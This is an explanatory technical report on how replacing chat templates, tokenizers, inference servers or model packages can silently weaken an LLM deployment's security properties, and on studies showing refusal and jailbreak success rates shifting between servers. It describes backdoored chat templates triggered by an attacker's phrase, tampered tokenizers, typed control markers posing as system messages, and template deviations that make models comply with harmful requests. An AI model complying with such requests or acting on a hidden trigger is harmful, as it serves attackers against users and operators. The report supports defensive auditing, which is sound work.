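# Security properties that silently change when machine-learning components are swapped

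## Which parts of a language-model system can be swapped, and what can be lost in a swap?

A large language model is a large set of numbers, the weights, that software uses to calculate how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. Many developers publish their weights so that anyone can download and run the model. To run it, other software has to put the conversation in the format used in training, turn it into numbers, do the calculation, turn the result back into words and pick out any request to run a function. Different groups write these components, and operators replace them one at a time to gain speed, use cheaper hardware or install an update.

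Operators routinely replace components, and a replacement can accept the same requests and give equally sensible answers but lack a protection the operator relied on. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, warns that inference (running a trained model) is "not a transparent channel between a checkpoint and a number", where a checkpoint is a saved version of the model's weights. Verma is writing about test scores, but Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, extend the concern to safety. They describe a "deployment gap" in which researchers validate a model on a reference implementation, the version used as the standard for comparison, and operators then run it on faster software written by someone else.

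### One conversation through the chain

Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* includes a short conversation. The system message, in which an application's developer sets out how the model should behave, tells the chatbot to answer in the style of a pirate. The user message asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

The application sends these as a list of two messages, each with a role (system or user) and some content. *Chat Templates*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, observes that request formats have largely converged on OpenAI's. For example, the sample program in *Tool Calling*, a page of the manual for the popular open-source server vLLM, uses OpenAI's client library with the server address set to the local machine. An operator can therefore swap everything behind that address without rewriting the application.

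A model continues a single sequence and cannot take in a list, so a small program called the chat template first joins the two messages into one text. For Zephyr-7B, the model in Hugging Face's example, the text begins with a marker that opens the system's turn, followed by the pirate instruction and an end mark. The user's marker, the helicopter question and another end mark follow. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Mistral-7B-Instruct was built from the same base model as Zephyr but needs different markers, a pair that encloses each user message.

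The template normally comes with the model, as an attribute of the tokenizer, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists a setting that lets the operator supply a different template. The server ignores templates sent in requests by default, but another setting allows them. vLLM also ships edited templates. One is the official Llama 3.1 template, "tweaked so that it works better with vLLM". Another, for Mistral's models, adds a system prompt about tool use whenever the request lists tools, so the model reads instructions that came from neither the application nor the user.

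Templates are programs, usually written in a language named Jinja2, that need a template engine to run. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and the engine runs it every time a new message arrives, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains. NobodyWho, which makes software for running models locally, uses an engine written in Rust. Hugging Face's Transformers library uses the original Python engine, and the developers of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, wrote their own in C++. When NobodyWho compares the three, it mentions only a difference in speed, which it considers not worth arguing over, so the engines look interchangeable. Ollama, another popular program for local use, doesn't use Jinja2. Ollama's *Template* describes a system based on Go's template language, so somebody has to translate a model's template before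 Ollama can use it.

Next the tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example in which a tokenizer turns a four-word English sentence into six numbers, one for each word and two for the beginning and end. Those two represent control tokens, which are reserved for marking structure and are not ordinary text. According to NobodyWho's listing of Gemma 4's vocabulary, number 105 opens a turn in the conversation, 106 closes it and 46 introduces a tool call.

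Whether typed text can produce a control token depends on the tokenizer's design. According to Mistral AI's *Control Tokens*, the company's first models used ordinary text to mark the start and end of a user's message. The tokenizer broke each marker into perhaps three pieces, and a user who typed the same characters got the same pieces. Later versions reserve token numbers that correspond to no string. The documentation still prints the markers as text for readers, but the tokenizer never receives them in that form.

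The vocabulary comes with the model, often as a plain JSON file, while the code that applies it comes with the server or a library. Version 5 of Transformers makes this division explicit, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025). Developers do not always agree on which code is right. In *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*, Mistral AI treats its own library as the ground truth for its models, yet vLLM's operators can select Hugging Face's format for the same models where one exists. Components that work correctly on their own can also conflict. A template often inserts the beginning-of-sequence token, and a tokenizer that runs afterwards as a separate step may add a second copy. Raschka describes this duplication as silent in *Why Prompt Templates Matter*. Still, a tokenizer seems like a fixed part of the system. By NVIDIA's account,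 one tokenizer may serve hundreds of derivative models, and it usually stays the same when developers retrain the weights.

The token numbers for the pirate conversation now go to the inference server, the software that loads the weights and generates text from them. Examples include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama, and Pape and colleagues counted 200 such programs and services in January 2026. The server calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the model produces the token that ends its turn. Selection involves several adjustable steps, and their order affects the outcome. The operator's choice of server also determines which users' requests are computed together and which earlier calculations are kept for reuse. Little of this is visible from outside, because the weights and the request are the same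 on any server and the answers in pirate dialect look much alike.

The model outputs a new series of token numbers, and the tokenizer turns them back into words. In Hugging Face's example, the reply explains that helicopters are flying machines, not food. The software also has to hide some tokens from the reader, including most control tokens and, for models that write out their reasoning first, the reasoning.

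A chatbot that only talks needs nothing further, but many applications also let the model make tool calls, which are structured outputs requesting that the surrounding software run a function. If the user had asked about the weather in San Francisco, as in vLLM's sample program, the model would have written the name of a weather function, a city and a temperature unit. A parser has to find this call in the output and pass it on in a standard form. The format varies between model families. Qwen3 uses JSON, its successor Qwen3.5 uses nested tags, and Gemma 4 uses its own notation. NobodyWho complains that "seemingly every inference engine" has separate hard-coded routines for these formats.

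The operator of a vLLM server selects the parser at start-up, but how strictly the server holds the model to the declared tools depends on the request. If the request names a function or requires the model to call a tool, the server restricts generation to output that fits the declared format. If the request leaves the choice to the model, as is usual for assistants, the server applies this restriction only if the application has marked at least one tool as strict, the parser supports the restriction and the operator has not switched it off. Otherwise, the model writes freely and the parser extracts whatever looks like a call. The application receives tool calls in the same format whether or not generation was restricted.

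### The model package

Distributors supply several of these components together as a model package, which consists of the weights, the tokenizer files, the chat template and the accompanying settings. On Hugging Face, the package is often a folder, with the weights in some files and the rest in several small JSON files. GGUF, a format widely used for running compressed models locally, puts everything in one file. That file is meant to contain all the information a user needs to load the model, according to the GGUF specification in the documentation for ggml, the library underneath llama.cpp. Labelled fields hold the vocabulary, the type of each token (normal or control, for example) and the template.

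In practice, a GGUF file omits some information, and each server supplies it in its own way. NobodyWho lists the tool-call format as missing, and says that conversions to GGUF typically drop the field that marks where a model's reasoning begins and ends. The GGUF specification says that a tokenizer working from the embedded vocabulary may be less accurate than the original tokenizer, and recommends using the original where the software supports it.

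The people who make GGUF files are often not the people who trained the model. Developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers then produce the compressed versions that users run, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files. The format has fields for a model's source, but they are plain strings, and whoever writes the file can enter anything. The fields help honest people keep records, but they don't establish provenance, which is verifiable evidence of who produced a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

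### Functional failures and security failures

A badly chosen component often does visible damage. According to vLLM's *OpenAI Compatible Server*, a vLLM server answers every chat request with an error if the model has no chat template. Ollama instead gives an imported model a default template that passes on the user's words without markers. No error appears, but a model trained for chat must infer the structure of the conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), which introduced the feature, describes "severe, silent performance degradation" as the usual result of a wrong format. The software gives no warning, but users get poor answers, and sooner or later somebody complains.

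A security property is a condition that must hold for a system to be safe, even under hostile use. A system can lose one and still answer ordinary questions as well as before. For example, a pirate chatbot that has begun to accept typed text as system messages still handles the helicopter question exactly as it did before, so an attacker may be the first to discover the change. A silent change is the loss or weakening of a security property without an error, a warning or a visible change in the interface. Six security properties are at risk when operators swap components.

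| Property | What has to stay true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines what it declined when tested. | A chatbot that would not help to forge a prescription before a server update still will not help after it. |
| Text separation | A user's text cannot become a control token. | A customer who types the marker that opens a system message sends the model only some odd characters. |
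| Tool limits | The model can call only the tools that the application declared. | An assistant with a weather function and nothing else cannot delete a file. |
| Containment | A model file cannot run code on the host, the computer that loads it. | Opening a downloaded model does not give its maker access to the operator's passwords. |
| Request isolation | One user's request neither reveals nor alters another's. | A patient on a clinic's shared server cannot learn what another patient asked. |
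| Package integrity | The files are those that the developer published. | The template in a volunteer's compressed copy matches the one in the original release. |

Sometimes no component is clearly responsible for enforcing a security property. For example, according to vLLM's manual, the application is responsible for handling the tool calls it gets back. An application that checks every function name against its own list of allowed tools keeps its tool limits regardless of what the parser does. If it instead runs every call it receives, those limits depend on the server's settings, which the application's builder may never have looked at.

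### How a swap loses a property

Sometimes the cause is a default setting that neither the request nor the model package records. Many GGUF files omit the order of the selection steps and rely, in NobodyWho's words, on "whatever llama.cpp does by default". A different server may have a different default, and although its manual may well mention the setting, an operator has to know to look for it. Defaults can also affect whether requests are isolated from one another. Servers save work by keeping the calculations for the opening of a prompt and reusing them when another prompt opens the same way. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, says that by default all requests can share these stored calculations, and that a user may be able to tell from a faster response that somebody else's prompt began with the same words. To keep requests separate, the application must attach a secret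 value to each one. An application moved from a server with separate storage for each customer would still work without that value, but it would lose the separation.

A swap can also remove a security property that the replaced component itself provided, and the template engine of llama.cpp is the best example. Once a template has merged everything into one plain string, nobody can tell a genuine marker from one that a user typed. The llama.cpp engine can therefore label each stretch of text by origin and keep the label while the template cuts and joins the pieces, so that the server can refuse to read user text as control tokens. This works only if the calling program turns labelling on and the software that receives the text acts on the labels. Minja, an engine that llama.cpp used earlier, explicitly leaves prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input) out of scope.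 Both engines run the same templates, so an operator who replaced the newer engine with Minja would see the same text for every ordinary conversation but would lose the labels.

The llama.cpp developers acknowledge a drawback to this protection. Some templates build a marker from the role name in the request, and the engine treats that marker as user text, so the marker no longer works as intended. An operator may notice this fault quickly and go back to an engine without labels, with no sign that the protection is gone.

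The remaining cause is deliberate tampering, in which someone replaces a legitimate part with a hostile copy. NVIDIA notes that a tokenizer file is readable text, far easier to edit than the weights, and that someone with write access to it can make the words on the user's screen differ from what the model computes. Fogel and colleagues describe how a distributor can also alter the chat template inside a GGUF file, leave the weights unchanged, and publish the result as a normal compressed copy. Files that a server creates for itself need protection too. According to vLLM's security guide, the server loads its cache without checking integrity, and some of the cached formats can run code, so anyone with write access to the cache directory may be able to run code on the host.

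Tampering and accident can look alike from outside. The same guide warns that a vLLM plugin can register an address that the server already uses and "silently replace its behavior", and it attributes this to plugins that are "malicious or buggy". Tampering differs in that somebody may have designed the change to survive inspection. An operator who suspects that a new template engine has dropped its labels can check by typing a marker and looking at the result. But the altered templates of Fogel and colleagues produce the same text as the originals until a message contains a phrase the attacker chose, so an operator who does not know the phrase can test for a long time without using it.

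## Why do two inference servers give different answers from the same weights?

A model's answers can change when an operator moves it to another inference server, even if nobody has tampered with anything. Pape and colleagues measured this by running the same weights on several servers under conditions as equal as they could make them. They traced the largest differences to hidden default settings, which an operator can correct. Many smaller ones came from the order in which each server does its arithmetic, which is hard to change without affecting the server's speed.

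### Six programs with the same weights

One count of 200 programs and services includes 121 libraries that operators run on their own hardware, 51 managed platforms and 28 routers that pass requests to other providers. Researchers often don't say which one they used. Among 2,257 conference papers whose authors ran models locally and released no code, only 36% named the server.

Pape and colleagues tested five servers (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference implementation. They used five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The benchmarks were GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), a set of factual questions and a set of programming tasks.

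To control for other differences, the researchers ran every model in FP16, which stores each number in 16 bits, on the same type of graphics processor (GPU). The servers handled one request at a time and used greedy decoding, so sampling added no randomness. The researchers applied the chat template themselves and sent each server the finished text, which ruled out differences between template engines. They repeated every run with twelve random seeds.

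The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that three of the models solved on each program.

| Program | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 84.23 | 78.47 | 90.83 |
| vLLM | 83.85 | 78.32 | 90.47 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 78.24 | 90.45 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 73.54 | 90.45 |
| Ollama | 74.30 | 61.87 | 90.75 |

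The DeepSeek model scored 16.60 points lower on Ollama than on the reference, the widest gap in the study. But three of the five servers stayed within a quarter of a point of the reference on that model, and Qwen3 4B scored about the same on every server. The two 30-billion-parameter models' scores also barely changed on GSM8K. On GPQA, all five models' scores varied by 3.45 to 8.59 points, though with only 198 questions, a gap of 3.5 points is about seven answers.

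A change in score can also understate how many individual answers changed. Ollama and the reference disagreed on 27.37% of the DeepSeek model's GSM8K answers, or about 361 problems. The drop in score accounts for 219 of them. The other 142 or so were either gains and losses that cancelled out or wrong answers replaced by different wrong answers. On GPQA, the same model's outputs averaged over 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on the reference, which means much of its reasoning was missing.

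The gap remained on a different GPU, where the DeepSeek model scored 16.30 points lower on Ollama than on the reference, and when the researchers allowed random sampling. They didn't test larger models or hosted services, where a provider may change several components at once. In a small safety test, the success rate of attempts to make the DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests varied by 8.9 points between servers.

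### Settings that the request does not mention

One hidden default in Ollama adds a duplicate beginning-of-sequence token. The researchers' template had already inserted the token where the model required it, but Ollama added another even in raw mode, which is for prompts that need no further formatting. Removing the duplicate raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by 8.34 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.35.

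LMDeploy also added an extra token, but only for the DeepSeek model. Removing it raised the score from 73.54 to 78.24, the same as SGLang and llama.cpp, so that one token explains LMDeploy's lower score. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no such token.

The other default was Ollama's repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has appeared recently, to stop a model from repeating itself. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* gives the default window as the last 64 tokens. In the usual method, the server divides a positive score by the penalty. With a penalty of 1.1, a repeated token with a score of 11 drops to 10, and a new token with a score of 10.5 overtakes it. This can cause errors in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat earlier tokens. A model that has just worked out that a box holds 12 eggs needs to write 12 again on the next line, and the penalty pushes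 it towards some other number. Greedy decoding doesn't prevent this, because the server applies the penalty before it picks the highest score.

Pape and colleagues corrected the two defaults separately. Setting the penalty to 1.0, which turns it off, raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the gains from the two corrections add up to 19.02 points, more than the gap to the reference, so the effects probably overlap.

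Ollama incorporates llama.cpp, but an operator could not have inferred its penalty from that. The *llm sampling parameters guide* (2025) lists a default penalty of 1.0 for llama.cpp and 1.1 for Ollama. The defaults also differ for min-p, a setting that discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one. The guide lists 0.1 for llama.cpp and 0.0 for Ollama. The min-p difference has no effect under greedy decoding, but it can change the answer under random sampling, which most chatbots use.

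### Whether the defaults still hold

Ollama has since changed its default penalty. A copy of its *Modelfile Reference* from 23 April 2026 still listed 1.1, but by late November Ollama listed 1.0, which disables the penalty. If an operator updated between those dates and had never set the penalty, the model may have started behaving differently. It is probably better at arithmetic now, but any safety tests from before the update measured its behaviour with the penalty on.

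The reference page doesn't mention the extra beginning-of-sequence token. An operator can look for it by comparing the prompt token count that Ollama reports with the count from the model's own tokenizer for the same text. In *Ollama silently drops a history message larger than its context window*, Freeman (2026) used the reported count to find a different hidden change. If an earlier message is too long for the space available, Ollama versions 0.33.3 and 0.34.0 remove the entire message without an error or warning. If that message contained restrictions for the rest of the conversation, the model never receives them.

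Defaults have also differed between two addresses on the same server. According to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), when a request didn't set the temperature, which controls how random sampling is, Ollama's native address used the value packaged with the model, but its OpenAI-compatible address used 1.0. Version 0.40.14 removed this difference on 3 November 2026. Six days later, version 0.40.16 stopped another OpenAI-compatible address from silently cutting long inputs by default.

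Pape and colleagues tested software that is now old. They used Ollama 0.13.5, and by 21 November 2026 the current version was 0.40.17. They also used vLLM 0.10.2, and vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* alone contains 584 code changes. A current installation is unlikely to show the same 16.60-point gap, which is probably smaller now that the penalty is gone. The arithmetic causes will last longer, because they follow from how computers store numbers.

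### Why the order of addition matters

In FP16, 2048 + 1 + 1 can come out as 2048 or 2050, depending on the order of the additions. The format keeps only 11 significant binary digits, so between 2048 and 4096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding from left to right starts with 2048 + 1. The exact result, 2049, lies halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to the number whose last stored binary digit is zero, which here is 2048. Adding the second 1 gives 2048 again for the same reason. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 2048 + 2 is 2050, which FP16 can store exactly.

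Every layer of a language model computes sums of thousands of terms, and each server has its own optimized GPU programs, called kernels, for computing them. Kernels differ in how they divide a sum and in what order they combine the pieces. Some also keep the running total in a more precise format. Pape and colleagues found that llama.cpp and Ollama keep it in FP32, which has 24 significant binary digits. In FP32 the example gives 2050 in either order, so these servers avoid that rounding error but can disagree with a server that makes it.

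The researchers compared the calculation layer by layer and found that small differences built up across layers until the most probable token changed, with no single place where the calculation went wrong.

A small rounding difference can change which token the server picks when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring FP16 numbers are 1/128 apart. Suppose the pirate chatbot is about to greet its user, and "Ahoy" has a score of 14 while "Arr" is one step below. A rounding difference of one step can produce a tie, and two steps can reverse the order. If the server then appends "Arr", the model continues from a different text. Later words may differ as a result, and nothing in the process makes the two versions match again. For a reasoning model, an early difference can lead to a different method of solving the problem. Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama departed from the reference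 as early as the 12th token on GPQA, although the hidden defaults may have contributed to that.

Servers can give different answers even when the top-scoring tokens are exactly tied. PyTorch, which the reference is built on, always picks the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy searches for the highest score with several processes at once, so its choice depends on their timing. When Pape and colleagues changed LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model's GPQA score fell by 3.54 points. LMDeploy had apparently gained seven correct answers by luck, and there is no reason to expect the same luck on another benchmark.

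### Other people's requests and earlier requests

Servers process requests in batches because a single request leaves much of a GPU idle. The batch size can affect the order of addition. With one request, a kernel may split a long sum among many workers and then combine their partial results. With a hundred requests, it may give each sum to one worker, which adds the terms in sequence. In the example above, the split could put the two 1s together and give 2050, while the single worker would get 2048. The same text can therefore produce different results depending on how many other people are using the server.

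Verma tested this by sending one fixed prompt to Qwen3-8B alone and in four different batches. In the batch of eight, the answer differed from the solo answer starting at the 58th token, while in the three larger batches it stayed the same. Five later repetitions with this model produced no differences, so the experiment shows that batching can change an answer but not how often. The model gpt-oss-20b was less stable, producing three or four different texts from one prompt across the five conditions. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. A rounding difference might change which sub-networks a token goes through, but Verma did not record these choices and cannot confirm the explanation.

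Prefix caching, the reuse of stored calculations for the opening of a prompt, has a similar effect. The server processes a new system message together with the user's question, but once the message is cached, it processes only the question. Dividing the work differently may change the rounding even when the text is identical. Pape and colleagues found prefix caching on by default in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp.

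How much the server reuses also depends on the model. Freeman (2026) tested fifteen local models on Ollama 0.34.0 in *On Ollama, a model's memory type and its runner decide how much*. Eight reused the stored prompt in all but one of 120 new conversations. Four others, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token, recalculated about the last 1,024 tokens every time. An operator who changes only the model may therefore also change how the server divides up each prompt.

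Verma tested prefix caching on GSM8K problems and found that turning the cache on changed the wording of 34% to 47% of answers, depending on the model. Average accuracy hardly changed (by −0.10 to +0.90 points), but 1.1% to 2.0% of problems went from a right answer to a wrong one, and a similar or slightly larger number went from wrong to right. These changes cancel out in a benchmark average, but not for a security property such as refusal, because an unnecessary refusal doesn't make up for a harmful answer elsewhere.

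### Changing one part inside a server

Such differences can appear even when an operator changes only one part of the server. vLLM offers several implementations of attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. Verma kept the server, model, prompts and greedy decoding the same and switched only the attention implementation, from FlashAttention to FlashInfer. Both calculate the same formula.

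The switch changed the text of 52% to 55% of Qwen3-8B's answers, depending on the length limit. It changed 39.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 43.0% of Mistral 7B's. When Verma repeated runs without switching, the text differed in only 0.86% of cases, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the changes.

The effect on correctness is less clear. With enough room to finish its answers, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, but the difference was measured on one set of 256 problems and could easily reverse on another. The experiment also covered only mathematics and one version of vLLM. It does establish that knowing a text was generated with vLLM is not enough to reproduce it.

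### When the difference is a bug

Developers can easily blame rounding for any unexpected output, but sometimes the cause is a bug. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 929 bugs from the public records of llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM up to December 2024, and sorted them into six symptoms and 28 root causes. About 65% were crashes, which operators are unlikely to miss. The rest included unexpected output (13%), features that failed while the server kept running (11%) and errors with no visible sign (1%).

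In 102 cases the model produced the wrong tokens. The fault was often obvious, as in the 37 cases of garbled characters. But in 17 cases the only symptom was that output varied between environments or optimizations even with all randomness switched off. Rounding differences can produce the same symptom. In one such report, vLLM's text differed from the original model's because of a fixable error in the code that represents each token's position.

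The share of silent errors is probably an underestimate, because Liu and colleagues counted bugs that somebody had noticed, reported and resolved. Faults without symptoms are the least likely to be noticed. Eight of the twelve silent errors they counted occurred during model conversion, when a tool wrote a file that looked complete but was wrong.

A more recent bug shows how such a fault can get past an automatic check. An application can ask a server to answer in fixed fields, and Ollama 0.35.1 sometimes sorted those fields alphabetically before passing them on. In a case reported in September 2026, the small model Gemma 3 1B then put the colour in the animal field and the animal in the colour field. Blanco (2026) explains in *Ollama 0.35 reordena el orden de claves JSON sin avisar* that the answer still passed validation because each field was present and contained text.

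Updating an inference server can introduce these bugs as easily as switching to a different one. In the forum thread *Nemotron3 super 120Gb on ollama v0.30.x-v0.31.2 is broken* (2026), a user reports that a model failed at tool requests on recent versions of Ollama but completed 20 out of 20 after the user went back to version 0.24.0. This is one person's experience, but the fact that downgrading Ollama fixed the problem shows that the weights were not at fault.

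### What an operator can correct

The hidden defaults are the easiest to correct. An operator can set the temperature, the repetition penalty and the other sampling settings explicitly, so that a new server or version does not apply its own defaults. Comparing token numbers before and after the swap will reveal an added or missing control token. These corrections had the largest effects in the study by Pape and colleagues.

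The arithmetic, however, varies because of the techniques that make servers fast. For Qwen3 30B, the reference implementation produced about 12 tokens per second and SGLang about 137 on the same GPU. Few operators would give up that speed for closer agreement with the reference.

Some optimizations can be turned off, but this can slow the server. When Verma ran 40 queries that shared an opening of about 3,000 tokens, each took 5.4 to 8.3 times as long without prefix caching. Another optimization, CUDA graphs, records a series of GPU operations and replays it as a unit. Turning it off reduced throughput by 38% in one of Verma's tests, while Pape and colleagues found that doing so changed GPQA scores by at most 1.52 points, or three questions. Other causes have no off setting, so the researchers had to modify LMDeploy's code to change how it handles ties.

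A deterministic mode addresses the problem more directly by using kernels that add numbers in a fixed order and settle ties by a fixed rule. If the order also stays the same for every batch size, engineers call the kernels batch-invariant, and a user's answer no longer depends on how many other people are using the server. These kernels tend to be slower because they can't switch to the fastest arrangement for each batch. Pape and colleagues recommend deterministic mode as an option for testing and debugging, not as the default for a busy service.

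Two servers can each give the same result on every run and still differ from each other. One could always add from left to right and get 2048, while another could always add the small numbers first and get 2050. In the study, the DeepSeek model's GPQA score was the same for all twelve seeds on every program, but it was 33.33% on the reference, 31.82% on llama.cpp and 33.84% on vLLM.

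## Does the model still refuse the same requests on another server?

A model that answers science questions differently on two servers can also differ in which harmful requests it refuses. In published tests, the share of refusal results that changed ranged from one in 600 to nearly half, mainly because the researchers changed different things. The largest figure comes from a very small model, in a comparison where the prompt format may have changed along with the server.

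### Why refusal depends on format

Developers train a chat model in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to continue ordinary text such as web pages and books, and nothing teaches it to stop at a harmful passage. In later stages, it trains on conversations in its own format, with markers around each turn, and learns to refuse certain requests.

In many training examples, a harmful request, such as one for help forging a prescription, appears between the chat template's markers and is followed by a refusal. If a server leaves out the markers, the request looks like a sentence from any document, and more of that document becomes a plausible continuation. Smaller departures from the template, such as a missing system message or a duplicate control token, may weaken the refusal without removing it. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2024) found that departures from the expected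 template could lead safety-trained models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse.

A change of format can affect refusal much more than a rounding difference can. The first word often determines whether the model refuses, because a model that has begun with "Sorry" rarely goes on to comply. Suppose it gives "Sorry" a probability of 70% and "Sure" 26%. Pape and colleagues found that most servers typically changed the probability of the leading token by less than about 1% of its value, which would keep "Sorry" between 69.3% and 70.7%. A change that small could alter which word is more likely only if the two were nearly tied. A different template changes the text the model reads, so it can move the probabilities much further.

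Refusal may also be more fragile than other abilities. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) cites research in which refusal depended on a compact pattern in a model's internal calculations. In that research, small edits to the weights damaged refusal but left other abilities mostly intact. These edits were deliberate, so the findings make an accidental loss of refusal plausible but don't show that it happens.

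### The same text on every server

Pape and colleagues ran two of their models on JailbreakBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and attempts to get past a model's refusals. They measured the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get the harmful result. They sent the same finished text to every server, so the test leaves out most differences in format.

Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every server, with an attack success rate of 2% on vLLM. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B complied with 51.8% of the prompts on vLLM, and its rate varied by 8.9 percentage points across servers. That would be about nine requests on JailbreakBench's standard set of 100 harmful behaviours. The rate on vLLM varied by only about one point between runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Pape and colleagues say the choice of server had not previously been recognized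 as a security variable.

The result matters less for operators than that phrase suggests. The DeepSeek model already complied with about half of the prompts on vLLM, so nobody should have been relying on it to refuse, and the model that did refuse reliably did so on every server.

The cause of the 8.9-point spread in refusals is also unknown. Pape and colleagues corrected the hidden defaults, such as Ollama's repetition penalty, only on the mathematics and science benchmarks. The DeepSeek model lost more accuracy to those defaults than any other model they checked, so the defaults could also explain some or all of the spread.

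### A swap that changes more than the server

An operator who moves from Ollama to vLLM usually changes the model package too, because Ollama runs GGUF files and vLLM normally runs Hugging Face's folder format. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026), which covers this kind of move, found much larger differences. It compares Ollama, vLLM and Text Generation Inference (TGI), Hugging Face's inference server, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

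The researchers ran each model on Ollama in two compressed versions, with roughly 4 and 8 bits per weight, and on vLLM and TGI with 16-bit weights. Each model answered the same 868 prompts in all four set-ups with greedy decoding, producing 10,416 answers in total.

The report's headline figure, a composite safety score, was 0.858 for Llama 3.2 1B on Ollama with 4-bit weights and 0.628 on vLLM. But only 220 of the 468 prompts behind this score test refusal. The others test for social stereotypes (198) and common misconceptions (50).

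The table gives only the refusal results, as the percentage of harmful requests each model refused. The plain requests are 100 prompts from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. The jailbreak test has 120 prompts, which present each of 30 harmful requests once plainly and three times disguised to get past refusal.

| Model and test | Ollama, 4-bit | Ollama, 8-bit | vLLM | TGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
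| Llama 3.2 1B, plain requests | 88.0 | 95.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, jailbreak test | 92.5 | 98.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, plain requests | 54.0 | 49.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak test | 89.2 | 94.2 | 58.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, plain requests | 98.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, jailbreak test | 63.3 | 71.7 | 57.5 | 45.8 |

If the scores are right, an operator who tested Llama 3.2 1B on Ollama with 8-bit weights would have seen it refuse almost every jailbreak prompt, but the model would have refused only half of them once deployed on vLLM. Llama 3.2 3B also refused fewer jailbreak prompts on vLLM than on Ollama, but it refused more of the plain requests. This is odd, since disguising a request is supposed to make a model more likely to comply.

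Banterhearts argues that the swap harms safety in particular, because Llama 3.2 1B's average on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed between 32% and 36% in all four set-ups. This is weak evidence, because guessing among four options gives about 25%, so the average had little room to fall. Llama 3.2 3B's score on the knowledge test fell from about 60% on Ollama to 49% on vLLM and TGI. Whatever changed with the server seems to have affected more than refusal, at least for that model.

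### What could explain the drop?

The difference between Ollama and the other two servers probably comes from something that vLLM and TGI shared and Ollama did not. vLLM and TGI, which ran the same weights, had composite scores within 1 point of each other and got the same safety result on 95.7% of prompts. Ollama agreed with either of them on only about 72%. Compression is not the main cause, because the composite scores for the 4-bit and 8-bit versions on Ollama differ by at most 3 points.

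Banterhearts gives the chat template as the suspected cause of the difference. The GGUF file and the Hugging Face folder each carry their own template, and the two may format the same conversation differently. The answers look like responses to different prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap in wording, the two Ollama versions scored 0.67 when compared with each other, and vLLM and TGI scored 0.74, but Ollama and vLLM scored less than 0.28.

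Other differences could have the same effect, and Banterhearts rates its own explanation as "supported but not proven". The tokenizer code changed with the server. The Llama weights also came from different distributors: one set came from Ollama's library, and the other was republished by Unsloth, a company that makes training software. Ollama's repetition penalty may also have contributed. The report fixes the temperature, random seed and answer length but lists no penalty, and Ollama's documentation still included the old default when the test took place.

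The scoring is a more serious problem. Banterhearts counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of about 15 phrases typical of refusals, and then had a second language model judge the same answers. Agreement between the two methods was only 0.11 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They disagreed on 14% to 18% of the answers from Ollama, but on about a third of those from vLLM and TGI, where refusals seemed to fall sharply. If the models on those servers refused in words that the phrase list missed, the true drop is smaller than the one measured. Banterhearts offers a similar explanation for the strange result on Llama 3.2 3B's plain requests.

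Banterhearts also ran each set-up only once. It had tested the two Llama models with 4-bit weights on Ollama in an earlier experiment, and Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate differed by about 7 points between the two experiments. That difference casts doubt on some of the smaller gaps, but not on Llama 3.2 1B's drop of 34 to 48 points.

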